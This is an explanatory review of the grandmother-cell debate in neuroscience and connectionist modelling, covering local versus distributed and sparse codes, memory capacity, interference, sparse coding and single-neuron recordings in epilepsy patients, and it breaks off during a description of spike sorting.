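# Grandmother Cells and Distributed Representations in Brains and Artificial Neural Networks

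## The two hypotheses and where they came from

A grandmother cell is a neuron that stands for one familiar person, object or word, such as one's grandmother. Neuroscientists have long debated whether brains contain such cells. One hypothesis is that single neurons, or sets of neurons that all do the same job, each stand for one thing. The other is that each neuron helps represent many things, and only the pattern of activity across a population identifies what a person sees or thinks of. Psychologists have had the same debate about the small artificial networks they build as models of the mind. The debate has resumed over the much larger networks behind image recognition and chatbots, because researchers can inspect every unit in them.

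### Firing rates, recordings and representation

A neuron signals by sending electrical impulses along its output fibre, the axon, to other neurons. An impulse lasts about a thousandth of a second and is nearly the same size every time, so the signal varies mostly in when and how often the impulses come. The firing rate is the number of impulses per second.

To measure it, a researcher lowers a fine wire, insulated except at the tip, into the brain until the tip is close to a cell, and then amplifies the tiny voltage changes there. One wire can pick up more than one cell. Hubel's Nobel lecture (1981) includes a trace from a single microelectrode that shows large impulses from one cell and smaller ones from another, recorded while a hand moved back and forth in front of a cat. Researchers separate such cells by the size and shape of their impulses. The method samples very few of the brain's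 neurons, and it favours active ones because a silent cell produces no impulses to detect.

Once researchers are recording from a cell, they usually vary some property of the stimulus and plot the firing rate against it, which gives a tuning curve. Parker and Newsome (1998), in *Sense and the Single Neuron*, call a neuron tuned if it responds most strongly to one value, or a narrow range of values, and less and less as the stimulus moves away from it. Auditory nerve fibres, for example, have a preferred sound frequency, and many cells in visual cortex have a preferred line orientation.

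For things like people and objects, there is no single property to vary, so researchers use two other measures. Selectivity is how few of the tested things a neuron responds to. Invariance is how similarly it responds to different presentations of the same thing, such as a person's photograph and written name. A neuron could be very selective but hardly invariant if, for example, it fired for one photograph of a grandmother but not another.

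None of this yet shows that a neuron represents anything. deCharms and Zador (2000), in *Neural Representation and the Cortical Code*, define a neural code as a system of rules and mechanisms by which a signal carries information. Edwards (2016), in *Distinguishing Representations as Origin and Representations as Input*, adds that a signal needs a receiver; for example, a neon sign represents a drink only if it provides an input to somebody in the street. By that standard, a pattern of firing represents a grandmother if it correlates with her presence or the thought of her, and if other neurons receive it and respond accordingly, so that the person says her name or gets up to greet her. A recording electrode gives evidence of the correlation but very little evidence of how other neurons use the signal.

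### Two ways to recognise a grandmother

When the grandmother walks into the room, large numbers of neurons in the eye and the early visual areas first respond to patches of light, edges and lines. None of these neurons responds specifically to her. The two hypotheses share this account of early vision but differ about what happens later.

On the grandmother-cell view, some neurons further along the visual pathway fire strongly when a person's grandmother appears, whether she faces the viewer or stands in profile, but not when other people appear. This is a local, or localist, code, in which each thing has its own dedicated neuron or neurons. Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, notes that the cell was originally supposed to respond through several senses, so that her voice would activate it as well as her face, and that the term later came to refer mostly to vision.

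On the rival view, no such neurons exist. Each cell in the population responds somewhat differently. One might respond to wrinkles, another to white hair, and another to several different old women. In a simple case with three cells, the first fires for the grandmother and the great-aunt, the second for the grandmother and a neighbour, and the third for the great-aunt and the neighbour. One firing cell narrows the choice to two people, but if the first two fire and the third stays silent, the person is the grandmother. A real population would have thousands of cells with graded firing rates, but the principle is the same. This is called a distributed code, or a sparse distributed code if only a small fraction of the neurons is active for any one thing.

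### From the pontifical cell to the grandmother cell

The local view descends from a much bolder idea. In 1890 the psychologist William James described a central or "pontifical" cell, to which consciousness is attached and on which all the other cells act so that their effects combine. That cell would have received everything, whereas a grandmother cell represents only one person or object. The physiologist Charles Sherrington rejected the idea in 1940 and proposed instead "a million-fold democracy whose each unit is a cell".

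Meanwhile, recordings showed that single neurons could respond selectively. In 1953 Horace Barlow described cells in the frog's retina as bug detectors, and in 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues at MIT reported that five classes of cell there each responded to a different pattern in space and time. Barlow (1969) recalled in *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons* that he and Keffer Hartline, who had both worked on the same cells, did not believe much of this at first. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel then found that cells at successive stages of the cat's visual cortex were more selective for pattern but less sensitive to where it fell in the visual field. If this progression continued far enough, it might end in cells for whole objects. But Hubel and Wiesel cautioned in 1965 that the three areas they had studied explained only a little of how animals perceive everyday shapes.

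In *Integrative Activity of the Brain* (1967), the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski extrapolated from Hubel and Wiesel's work. He proposed that the highest levels of each sensory system contain "gnostic units", from the Greek for knowledge, each responsible for one unitary perception, such as a face, a hand, an emotional expression or a place. Units for the same kind of thing would lie together in a "gnostic field". According to Gross's reconstruction, Konorski also drew on evidence from brain damage. Karl Pribram and Mortimer Mishkin had found that damage to the inferior temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain's temporal lobe, impairs monkeys' ability to tell visual patterns apart. Konorski also knew the agnosias, conditions in which a patient with brain damage can see but cannot recognise some kind of thing, from clinical work that included treating head wounds near the front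 in the Second World War. His theory predicted that destroying one gnostic field should abolish recognition of one category and leave the others intact, which a surgeon or neurologist could check.

Gross finds Konorski's map of fields remarkably close to the one that later recordings and brain imaging produced. He thinks it probably primed his own laboratory, which was the first to report monkey neurons selective for hands and faces. But a region for faces does not imply a neuron for one face. The agnosias Konorski relied on concern categories, and would occur just as well if the face region used a distributed code.

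The name came from a joke. Around 1969 Lettvin told MIT students about a fictitious neurosurgeon, Akakhi Akakhievitch, who finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, alive or stuffed, upside down, in a photograph or in a caricature. The hero of Philip Roth's novel *Portnoy's Complaint*, a man obsessed with his mother, comes in for help, and the surgeon removes every one of the cells. Afterwards Portnoy remembers a red dress that walked around the house but not who wore it, and the blintzes he ate on Thursdays but not who cooked them. He still understands what a mother is. His own is gone. Akakhievitch moves on to grandmother cells. (The abstract of Gross's article puts the story in 1967 and its text in about 1969. Roth's novel came out in 1969, which favours the later date, and the written version comes from a letter that Lettvin sent to Barlow in 1995.)

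The story is not quite consistent, because the cells respond to any mother, but removing them erases only Portnoy's concept of his own. Researchers used the term just as inconsistently in the journals. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, points out that few people knew the story before the mid-1990s, and that researchers went back and forth between a cell for one particular grandmother and a cell for grandmothers in general. Barwich also objects to treating gnostic units and grandmother cells as one concept, whereas Gross calls them virtually identical. At the time, the phrase was largely shorthand for a worry. In a 1979 passage that Barwich quotes, Hubel and Wiesel wrote that they doubted such a cell existed but had no good alternative to offer.

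Barlow offered an alternative in 1972, in an article subtitled "A Neuron Doctrine for Perceptual Psychology". He proposed that perception depends on "a rather small number of neurons" (quoted in *High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World*) out of a very large population that is mostly silent. Each active neuron responds to its own "trigger feature", a key pattern, and keeps responding when viewing conditions change. Barlow thought that one cell could not represent all the aspects of a percept at once, so several cells would have to be active together. For example, the grandmother may be smiling, standing by the door and wearing a new coat. He called these cells cardinal cells, because cardinals rank below popes and there are more of them.

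Writers on both sides have treated this article as a forerunner of their own view or as a position to argue against. It appears to lie between the two hypotheses. Individual neurons carry a good deal of meaning in Barlow's scheme, but only a combination of them specifies what a person sees, which makes the scheme close to a sparse distributed code. Barlow later went further, and Roy (2013), in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, cites him as holding that grandmother cells exist and "can now be recorded from and studied reliably". Candidate cells had been found by then. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, both Lettvin's idea and Konorski's had been hard to test until electrodes in epileptic patients revealed cells like the one that responded to the actress Jennifer Aniston.

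### Cell assemblies and parallel distributed processing

The distributed view also began with studies of brain damage. Karl Lashley trained rats to run mazes, removed pieces of their cortex and tested them again. How much the rats forgot depended more on how much cortex they had lost than on which part. In his 1950 essay "In Search of the Engram", Lashley concluded that the neurons that keep the trace of one experience must also take part in countless other activities. This conclusion lasted even though mazes were a weak test of it, since a rat can find its way by sight, touch or smell and may rely on one when it loses another.

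Donald Hebb, who had studied with Lashley, supplied a mechanism in *The Organization of Behavior* (1949). He proposed that when one cell repeatedly helps to fire another, the connection between them grows stronger, so that cells that are often active together become an assembly. The assembly can keep firing for a while after the stimulus has gone, and activity in some of its cells can set off the whole assembly. One cell may belong to several assemblies.

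Hebb's cell assemblies are usually counted among the origins of distributed coding, but they belong there only if different assemblies share cells. If each familiar person had an assembly that shared no cells with any other, the result would be a local code with many copies of each cell. *Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices, and complementary-learning systems* (Page, 2017), which defends local codes, accordingly allows the "unit" that stands for a face to be a whole cell assembly.

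In the 1980s a group of psychologists and computer scientists turned the distributed view into working models, under the name parallel distributed processing (PDP). As McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton explained in *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, the group started from the observation that people are far better than machines at perceiving objects in natural scenes, understanding language and retrieving the right memory, though they are neither quicker nor more precise. A typical model, such as the one in McClelland and Rumelhart's (1985) *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information*, has many simple elements that excite and inhibit one another through connections of adjustable strength.

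The standard definitions of the two codes come from this school. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call a representation local if it uses one computing element for each entity. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many elements, and each element helps represent many entities. Such a network stores memories in its connection strengths, with no particular place for each memory. The connection strengths make certain patterns stable, so a partial description, such as "an intelligent actor and politician", can activate the full pattern for one person.

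Learning in a distributed network also spreads to similar items. If the network learns that chimpanzees like onions, the change in its connections affects every similar pattern, so its predictions about gorillas change too. A local network needs an extra process for that, such as letting activity leak from the chimpanzee unit to its neighbours. Hinton and colleagues admitted that a local network with such leakage is hard to tell from a distributed one, because many units are active in both. They also thought distributed codes were compatible with Konorski's kind of evidence, because different brain regions could handle different kinds of thing while using distributed codes within each region. They called this arrangement "local at a global scale but global at a local scale".

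These were arguments about what networks can do. The models were built mostly to explain behaviour, and their success was at best indirect evidence about what electrodes would record in a brain.

### Three questions under one name

By this point the dispute covered three separate questions: how many neurons respond to one thing, how many things one neuron responds to, and what information downstream neurons extract from the signals they receive. Much of the confusion in the later literature comes from treating evidence on one question as an answer to another.

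The number of neurons that respond to a person does not determine how many people each neuron responds to. Suppose that someone knows 10,000 people and that 100 neurons respond to each of them. With a million neurons available, each neuron can be reserved for a single person, but with only 10,000, the average neuron has to respond to 100 people. The grandmother activates 100 neurons in either case. The word "sparse" adds to the confusion, since researchers use it both for the fraction of neurons that one thing activates and for the fraction of things that activate one neuron.

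Having few active cells also doesn't guarantee that each one has a simple meaning. Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, cite the rat's hippocampus, a structure important for memory, where few cells are active at a time and each fires in a particular part of the rat's surroundings. The same cell can fire in entirely different places in two very similar enclosures.

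How many things a neuron responds to also depends on what counts as a thing. Plaut and McClelland give the example of a reading model with a layer of letter units below a layer of word units. The word "time" activates the letter units for t, i, m and e, and many other words also activate each of those units. The same letter units are therefore a local code for letters and a distributed code for words, so calling a code local means little without specifying the set of things it is local for.

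It is hardest to determine what downstream neurons receive. Edwards imagines a million visual neurons, of which 73,456 are active. Perhaps 6,228 of the active cells send branches to a given set of cells in the temporal lobe and 18,992 to a set in the frontal lobe. No receiving neuron then gets the complete pattern, which an experimenter might treat as *the* representation of the scene. Each gets its own selection of inputs, and many different representations exist side by side.

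Decoding studies, in which researchers infer from recorded activity what an animal saw, don't by themselves show which neurons the animal's brain relies on. *Grandmother cells much ado about nothing* (2016) uses recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, where researchers found neurons finely tuned to one category. When they left those neurons out of their analysis, they could categorise the stimuli just as well from the rest. The article takes this as a sign that the finely tuned cells play no causal role, but the result shows only that the other cells carried enough information. The researchers removed the finely tuned cells only from their calculation, so the monkeys' brains may still have relied on them. Testing this would require silencing the cells and observing the animals' behaviour.

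Such an intervention is easy in an artificial network. Plaut and McClelland observe that if one removes the unit for "time" from the reading model, the model can no longer recognize "time" as a word, though the units for all its letters still become active. They use this case to distinguish where a system's knowledge lies, which is in its connections, from which units are active.

### What a serious grandmother-cell hypothesis claims

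The best-known objection to grandmother cells is that if the wrong neuron died, a person would suddenly stop recognizing her grandmother. This would count against a brain with exactly one cell per person, but the surgeon in Lettvin's story had to remove thousands of cells to cure Portnoy, and Konorski also expected several units for each percept. Gross writes that because of this redundancy, losing a cell or two need not harm recognition at all.

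Page gives a definition precise enough to test. A system is localist for faces if, for every face it properly knows, at least one unit responds more to that face than to any other, and that maximal response indicates that the face is present. This definition allows any number of duplicate units, and it allows a unit to respond more weakly to other faces. Page's grandmother and great-aunt looked alike, so a cell for the great-aunt should respond noticeably to the grandmother and hardly at all to the wrestler Giant Haystacks. A researcher recording from that cell could use it to tell the grandmother from the wrestler, although it stands for neither of them. Finding that a neuron responds to several people, or carries information about them, therefore does not refute the hypothesis.

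Bowers, whose 2009 article reopened the dispute, adds in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells* that the theory concerns only familiar things. Nobody proposed a dedicated neuron for each stranger's face or each new sentence. In this version, a cell may respond somewhat to similar inputs, and recognition happens when its firing passes a threshold.

A better objection is clinical. The 2016 article reports finding no case of a patient who, like Portnoy, had lost the ability to recognise just one highly familiar object. If the duplicate cells lay side by side, a small stroke should occasionally produce such a patient. But if they were scattered among the cells for other people, no natural injury would destroy all of them and only them, so we would expect to find no such cases. The objection therefore counts only against clustered grandmother cells.

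These allowances make the hypothesis hard to distinguish from its rival by recording alone. With duplicates and partial responses, many cells are active for one person and each cell is active for many people, just as in a distributed code. Hinton and colleagues thought the main remaining difference was that a local code has a particular unit that acts as a "handle", to which it is easy to attach something arbitrary like a name. To identify such a unit in a brain, researchers would need to find a cell that fires more for the grandmother than for anything else they can think to show, and evidence that the neurons it feeds use its firing as a signal for her.

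## What local, sparse and dense codes can store and how each fails

Recordings alone distinguish poorly between the two hypotheses, so much of the argument has been about what each kind of code could do for a brain. The code has to supply enough patterns, and the brain has to be able to learn and read them, keep working after losing some cells, and handle several things at once.

### Counting the patterns

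If exactly one of 100 on-off neurons fires at a time, the group can represent 100 things. If exactly five fire, there are 75,287,520 possible patterns, the number of ways to choose five neurons from 100. If any number may fire, each neuron doubles the count, giving 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. In most of these patterns, about half the neurons are on. Földiák (2002), in *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, calls this a dense code.

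A local code can represent far fewer patterns than a dense code, but most of the dense code's extra capacity is useless. Földiák calls the power of dense codes "largely superfluous", because nobody has that many experiences. Földiák and Endres (2008) calculate in *Sparse coding* that about 40 neurons would be enough to give each moment of a lifetime its own pattern. Forty on-off neurons have about 1.1 trillion patterns, enough for a new one every 2.3 milliseconds for 80 years.

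A brain also could not tell all the patterns apart. Each of the 75 million five-neuron patterns has 475 neighbours that differ from it by only one swapped neuron. If one of the five neurons dies, the remaining four fit 96 different patterns. Confusion would be less likely if no two patterns shared more than one neuron, but the code could then hold at most 495 patterns, because the 100 neurons form 4,950 pairs and each pattern uses up ten of them. That is almost five times as many patterns as the local code offers, but far fewer than 75 million.

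Other neurons also have to read the code. In the usual simplified model, a receiving neuron multiplies each input by the strength of its connection, adds up the results and fires if the total passes a threshold. Suppose it should fire when exactly one of two input neurons is active. Each input must be strong enough to pass the threshold alone, so the neuron also fires when both are active, whatever the connection strengths. Dense codes produce many such cases, which take extra layers of neurons to resolve. Foldiak and Endres add that a dense population of more than a few thousand neurons is too large for a single neuron to read. A local code avoids the problem of combining inputs this way, because the receiving neuron only needs strong connections from the cells that represent the things it should respond to.

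### Measuring sparseness

Real neurons are not simply on or off, so counting the active ones requires an arbitrary cutoff. Treves and Rolls (1991), in *What determines the capacity of autoassociative memories in the brain?*, use a measure that works for graded firing rates:

a = (mean rate)² / (mean of the squared rates)

Sparseness, a, is the square of the mean firing rate divided by the mean of the squared rates. If one neuron out of ten fires at 10 impulses per second and the others are silent, the mean rate is 1 and the mean of the squares is 100/10 = 10, so a = 0.1. If all ten fire at the same rate, a = 1. If the rates are 10, 5, 5 and seven zeros, the mean is 2 and the mean of the squares is 150/10 = 15, so a = 4/15, or about 0.27. For on-off neurons, a is the fraction that are on. A low "sparseness" therefore means a sparse code, which can be confusing.

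The formula can measure sparseness in both senses, as the fraction of neurons that respond to a given stimulus or the fraction of stimuli that a given neuron responds to. If neurons are either on or off, the two fractions have the same average. Földiák shows this with a grid that has a row for each stimulus and a column for each neuron. Averaging over rows or over columns gives the same result, the number of active entries divided by the total number of entries.

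The sparseness measure *a* depends on what the experimenter counts as a response. If nine neurons fire at a background rate of 5 and the tenth fires at 20, *a* is about 0.68, which looks like a very distributed code. Subtracting the background from every rate lowers *a* to 0.1. Rolls (2016) reports both versions in *Cortical coding* for this reason, but regards the raw rates as what a receiving neuron gets.

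A low value of *a* can also mislead. If the same few neurons fired strongly for every stimulus, *a* would always be low, but the neurons would carry no information about which stimulus was present. Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno (2021), in *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates*, point out that the usual interpretation assumes that different stimuli activate unrelated sets of neurons. They found strongly correlated responses in every set of macaque recordings they examined.

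A high value of a does not rule out a local code either. Page simulated a network of 110 units, each of which responded most to a different one of 110 face pictures and less to the others the more they differed from it. The network was local by design and identified every face correctly, yet a was 0.85. Page concludes that sparseness measures are useless for deciding whether a code is local. That seems right for codes with graded responses, though a very high value would still exclude the simplest kind of grandmother cell, which responds to only one person.

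### How many memories fit in a network

The clearest case for sparse codes comes from the theory of associative memories, which are networks that restore a whole stored pattern from part of it, as the PDP group's did. In the version John Hopfield described in 1982, every neuron connects to every other. Storing a pattern strengthens the connection between any two neurons that are in the same state and weakens it between any two in different states. Retrieval starts the network from a damaged copy of the pattern, and each neuron then switches on or off according to its total input from the others until the neurons stop changing.

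Every stored pattern alters the same connections, so when the network restores one pattern, all the others add noise. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) gives a limit of about 0.138 patterns per neuron when about half the neurons are on in each pattern. For 100 neurons, that is about 14 patterns, but this is only a rough figure because the theory assumes a large network. The limit also allows a few errors in the restored pattern. If every neuron must be right, the number of patterns grows only as n/(2 log n) for n neurons, according to *Capacity of the Hopfield-Hebbian dynamics with correlated patterns* (2026), or about 11 for 100 neurons. Better learning rules raise the limit, but *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks* (2025) gives a theoretical ceiling of two patterns per neuron for networks of this kind,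 so 100 neurons can store at most about 200 of their 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns.

A network can store many more patterns when they are sparse. Treves and Rolls calculated that, as a approaches zero, the number of patterns it can store per connection onto each neuron grows in proportion to 1/(a ln(1/a)). This expression is 4.3 when a is 0.1 and 21.7 when a is 0.01, so making the code ten times sparser lets the network store about five times as many patterns.

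The total amount of stored information barely changes, though, because each sparse pattern contains less of it. An on-off neuron active 10% of the time can carry at most 0.47 bits per pattern, and one active 1% of the time can carry at most 0.08. At 1% activity, the network stores about five times as many memories as at 10%, but each contains about a sixth as much information.

This result depends on the learning rule. Sparse patterns resemble one another because most neurons are off in all of them, and under Hopfield's original rule this similarity causes so much interference that the number of memories stops growing with the size of the network. Treves and Rolls assume a rule that uses the difference between the sending neuron's firing rate and its average, so that the contributions of different patterns tend to cancel. They also assume that the patterns are random and independent, that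 each neuron has very many inputs, and that the other stored patterns are the only source of noise. They calculate when a memory can exist as a stable state, but such a memory can still be hard to retrieve, because near the storage limit the cue must already contain almost all of it.

Rolls and Treves (1990), in *The relative advantages of sparse versus distributed encoding for associative neuronal networks*, found a case where sparseness gives no advantage. If the receiving neurons add up their inputs with no threshold, and the learning rule subtracts the sending neuron's average activity, a network with N inputs can learn up to N independent associations however dense the patterns are. Without the subtraction, the only way to avoid all interference is to use patterns that share no neurons. If a fraction *a* of the neurons is active in each pattern, there are 1/*a* such patterns, or 20 when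 five neurons in 100 are active. When the neurons had a threshold, as real neurons do, sparse codes stored more under every learning rule Rolls and Treves considered.

Networks can also gain capacity by means other than sparseness. *On associative neural networks for sparse patterns with huge capacities* (2026) studies networks in which neurons interact in groups rather than pairs, and finds that this increases the capacity for sparse patterns, as earlier work had shown for dense ones. *Questioning the role of sparse coding in the brain* argues that silent synapses (connections that have no effect until learning switches them on) and inhibitory neurons could provide the fast learning and large memory that people usually credit to sparse codes. The theory therefore shows that a brain with simple learning rules would benefit from sparse memories, but not that it must have them, let alone that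 it should use only one neuron per memory.

### What happens when patterns share neurons

Shared neurons let a network that has learned about chimpanzees change its predictions about gorillas. For example, suppose three neurons connect to an output neuron that adds up its inputs and makes a child go over for a hug. Neurons 1 and 2 represent the grandmother, and each has a connection strength of 0.5, so she produces an output of 1. Neuron 3's connection strength is still 0. A great-aunt the child has never met looks rather like the grandmother, so she activates neurons 2 and 3 and produces an output of 0.5. If each woman had a single neuron that responded to nobody else, the great-aunt would produce an output of 0.

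Földiák considers the failure to generalize a serious problem for local codes. Anyone who can see fine distinctions never sees exactly the same thing twice, so past experience would be useless if it didn't carry over to similar sights. Rolls raises the same problem with the example of a grandmother who might wear a hat or glasses, and argues that a local code might need a separate cell for every way she could look.

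Page replies that his definition allows partial responses, so a grandmother in new glasses still activates her own unit more than anyone else's. *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information* (Bowers, Vankov and colleagues, 2015) gives another example, a model of reading aloud with local units for letters and their sounds. The model can pronounce a made-up word like "blap" because it has already learned the parts.

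These replies work because the two faces activate overlapping sets of units or the two words share letters. So generalisation needs overlap somewhere in the system, though not necessarily among the cells that identify the person. The overlap also has to be useful. Földiák notes that assigning every item a random set of neurons could give the same sparseness, but the overlaps would then mean nothing. Földiák and Endres give the example of a tiger among leaves. Someone who has learned to run away from it needs to apply that lesson to the next tiger, whatever colour the leaves are, and this is much easier if some neurons respond to the tiger separately from the foliage.

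The same overlap causes errors when similar things need different responses. Suppose neurons 2 and 3 represent a new neighbour instead of a great-aunt, and the child should not hug her. The output should be 0 but is 0.5. A standard error-correcting rule lowers both active connections by 0.25, which corrects the response to the neighbour but reduces the response to the grandmother to 0.75. Each further stranger who shares a neuron with the grandmother can reduce it again. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the extreme form of this problem, now called catastrophic interference, in which a network quickly loses old items when it learns new ones.

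Meeting the two women alternately solves the problem, because some connection strengths suit both. The error for the grandmother falls from 0.25 to about 0.06 after one more round and keeps shrinking fourfold with each round. But this interleaved practice is slow and requires the old examples to keep coming back. If each woman had separate neurons, learning about one would not disturb what the child had learned about the other. Bowers and colleagues credit David Marr's 1971 work with suggesting that the hippocampus uses very sparse codes for this reason, since people have to remember events they experience only once.

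McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly combined the two arrangements in 1995. In their theory, the hippocampus learns new events quickly with sparse patterns, then passes them gradually to the cortex, where they mix with old knowledge stored in a distributed form. Plaut and McClelland expect a similar division between tasks, with networks tending to develop denser activity when similar inputs need similar outputs, and sparser activity when the pairings are arbitrary, as with faces and names.

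Page objects that the theory does not explain where the old examples come from. To practise an old face-name pair, the cortex needs the correct name to compare its own answer with, but the only copy of that name is in the cortex, whose answer changes as it learns. In 1997, Robert French had proposed feeding the cortical network random inputs before the new learning starts, recording its answers and practising those along with the new items. Page doubts that random inputs would produce many actual faces and names. This is a good objection if the cortex rehearses entirely by itself, but people also meet old friends again and hear others use their names, which gives the cortex some correct examples.

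Sharing neurons among patterns helps most obviously when cells die. If five neurons represent the grandmother and no other pattern shares more than one of them, the other four still identify her easily after one dies. This protection depends on leaving most of the 75 million possible patterns unused, and a code that used them all would have none. A local code relies instead on duplicate cells, which localists already assume, and it may not need many. In Földiák's example, each unit works 99% of the time and failures are independent. Two copies would then both fail only once in 10,000 times, which raises reliability to 99.99% but requires twice as many neurons.

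### The superposition catastrophe

So far only one person has been in the room. Christoph von der Malsburg pointed out in 1986 that distributed patterns become ambiguous when more than one is active, a problem now known as the superposition catastrophe. Suppose that four neurons represent four people as follows:

| Person | Active neurons |
|---|---|
| Grandmother | 1 and 2 |
| Neighbour | 3 and 4 |
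| Great-aunt | 1 and 3 |
| Postman | 2 and 4 |

When the grandmother and the neighbour are both present, all four neurons fire. All four also fire for the great-aunt and the postman, so the combined pattern doesn't show which pair is present. With one neuron for each person, only the grandmother's and the neighbour's cells would fire, which would identify the pair.

When several items are active at once, other stored items can seem to be present too. Földiák calls these extra items "ghosts", and sparse codes produce fewer of them. Suppose that 100 neurons store 10,000 random patterns of five active neurons each. Two items that share no neurons activate ten neurons, which contain 252 possible sets of five. Each other stored pattern has a 252 in 75 million chance of being one of those sets, so the chance of any ghost is about one in 30. With three such items, the expected number of ghosts rises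 to 0.4, and with five it is about seven. In a dense code where each item activates half the neurons, five items would together activate about 97 neurons, and more than a thousand of the 10,000 patterns would fit within them.

People can keep several words in mind at once, so Bowers and colleagues think the superposition catastrophe may explain why some cortical neurons are so selective. They have trained artificial networks on tasks that require this ability to see whether selective units appear. The argument is weaker against a sparse code than against a dense one, since a large enough sparse code could hold several items at once with few errors. It also assumes that all the patterns are active in the same neurons at the same time. A brain might avoid the problem by using different neurons for each pattern or activating the patterns one at a time.

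### Yellow Volkswagens

Local codes have a related problem with combinations. Suppose there are single cells for yellow, red, Volkswagen and bus. A yellow Volkswagen next to a red bus activates the same four cells as a red Volkswagen next to a yellow bus. Adding a cell for yellow Volkswagens would distinguish the two scenes, but the brain would also need cells for red Volkswagens, yellow buses and so on. Page traces the term "yellow-Volkswagen cells" to a 1980 article by Harris. Ten colours and 1,000 kinds of object make 10,000 combinations. Including ten sizes, ten directions of movement and 100 positions raises the total to 100 million, and further features would raise it again.

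Plaut and McClelland question whether each individual object could have its own cell, using as examples Plaut's 2001 Volkswagen Jetta, a tulip on McClelland's dining table and a piece of toast that Bowers might have eaten on the morning of 28 February 2009. Bowers would have seen that slice only once, so no cell could have learned to recognise it beforehand. Doris Tsao, who studies face recognition in monkeys, raised a similar difficulty in an interview that Bowers quotes. She said that a person could in principle recognise any of some six billion people, but the brain doesn't have six billion cells for faces.

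Bowers replies that only familiar things need their own cells. McClelland needs a cell for that particular tulip only if he can tell it from other tulips. Otherwise a general tulip cell is enough, and the many other cells active at earlier stages of vision supply the details of the flower's appearance. This refutes the simple counting argument, because a person knows far fewer individual things than could exist.

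A local code leaves open which categories get a cell. Toast can be white or brown, pale or burnt, with butter or with Marmite, and any of these differences might matter on some occasion. Plaut and McClelland argue that wherever the localist stops adding cells, some distinction that matters will be missing. If the localist instead stores every slice in its own cell and recognises a new one by its similarity to all of them, the knowledge used for recognition is spread over many cells, so the code for toast is hardly local.

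A localist can accept much of this. *Connectionist modelling in psychology* (Page, 2000) defines a localist model as one that has local representations, even if it also has distributed ones, so a localist model could have a cell for the grandmother and a distributed pattern for her new coat. But the local cells would then explain only part of what a person sees, and they may explain little about how a person sees new combinations.

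### Sparse coding as a middle course

Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed in 1996 how a network could find a sparse code for itself, without anyone deciding in advance what its units should stand for. The network has to rebuild small patches of natural photographs by adding together features, which are themselves small patterns of light and dark. Each feature belongs to one unit, and the unit's activity determines how much of it to add. If φᵢ is the feature of unit i and cᵢ is its activity, training minimises

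E = Σ (patch − Σᵢ cᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ S(cᵢ)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, summed over all pixels. The second penalises activity, and λ sets how much sparseness matters compared with accuracy. If λ is zero, only accuracy counts, and if it is very large, the units stay silent and the network reconstructs nothing.

The shape of the penalty S determines whether it favours sparse codes. Suppose one unit can reproduce a pattern in a patch with an activity of 1, and two other units can reproduce it together with activities of about 0.71 each. If S is the size of the activity, the total penalty is 1 for the single unit and about 1.41 for the pair, so minimising S favours the single unit. If S were the square of the activity, the penalty would be 1 in both cases, and S would not favour the sparser solution. Foldiak and Endres explain that a suitable penalty must rise no faster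 than the activity, at least for large activities, so that a few strong responses have a smaller penalty than many weak ones. Olshausen and Field also used log(1 + c²), which rises more and more slowly as the activity c grows.

Training alternates between two steps over many patches. With the features fixed, the network finds the activities that give the lowest E for each patch. It then adjusts the features slightly to reduce the remaining error, keeping their overall strength constant. Otherwise, it could lower the penalty just by making the features stronger and the activities smaller. The resulting features are mostly short edges at particular places and orientations. They resemble the patterns that best drive the simple cells Hubel and Wiesel found in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes.

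Each edge unit helps reconstruct very many photographs, and several units together represent each patch. The code for patches is therefore distributed, and none of the units resembles a grandmother cell, even though each has a fairly clear meaning. *Sparse coding of sensory inputs*, a 2004 review by Olshausen and Field, lists four advantages of sparse codes: they increase the capacity of associative memories, make the structure of natural signals explicit, are easier for later stages to read, and save energy.

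The match with simple cells is good evidence that sparseness and accurate reconstruction together can account for some properties of early vision, but weaker evidence about how sparse the brain's code is. *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* applies the Treves-Rolls measure to such models and shows that their activity can become less sparse as they learn, even though training penalises activity throughout.

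## Neurons in the human temporal lobe that respond to one person or thing

The best candidates for grandmother cells come from people with severe epilepsy. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) explains how researchers are able to record from these cells. Drugs fail to control the seizures in about a quarter of patients. Surgeons can help some of these people by removing the tissue where the seizures start, but they have to find it first. If scans and scalp electrodes leave doubt, they insert electrodes deep into the brain, and the patient stays in hospital for a few days to a couple of weeks while doctors wait for seizures.

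Some forms of epilepsy involve the medial temporal lobe, the inner part of the temporal lobe, so doctors often place electrodes there. This region contains the hippocampus, the amygdala and nearby areas of cortex, including the entorhinal and parahippocampal cortex. Each electrode is a hollow probe containing nine wires, each about 0.04 millimetres thick, that extend a few millimetres beyond the tip. Eight of them record from nearby neurons and the ninth provides a reference voltage. Doctors decide where the electrodes go on medical grounds alone, so researchers can't choose which brain regions to record from.

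### Finding the neuron and its picture

To separate the neurons recorded on each wire, software filters out slow voltage changes, marks each moment when the signal crosses a threshold, and groups the impulses by shape. A neuron can't fire again immediately after an impulse, so a group probably comes from one cell if its impulses are almost never less than three milliseconds apart. Other groups mix several cells that the software can't separate. Counts of "neurons" in these studies usually include both kinds of group.

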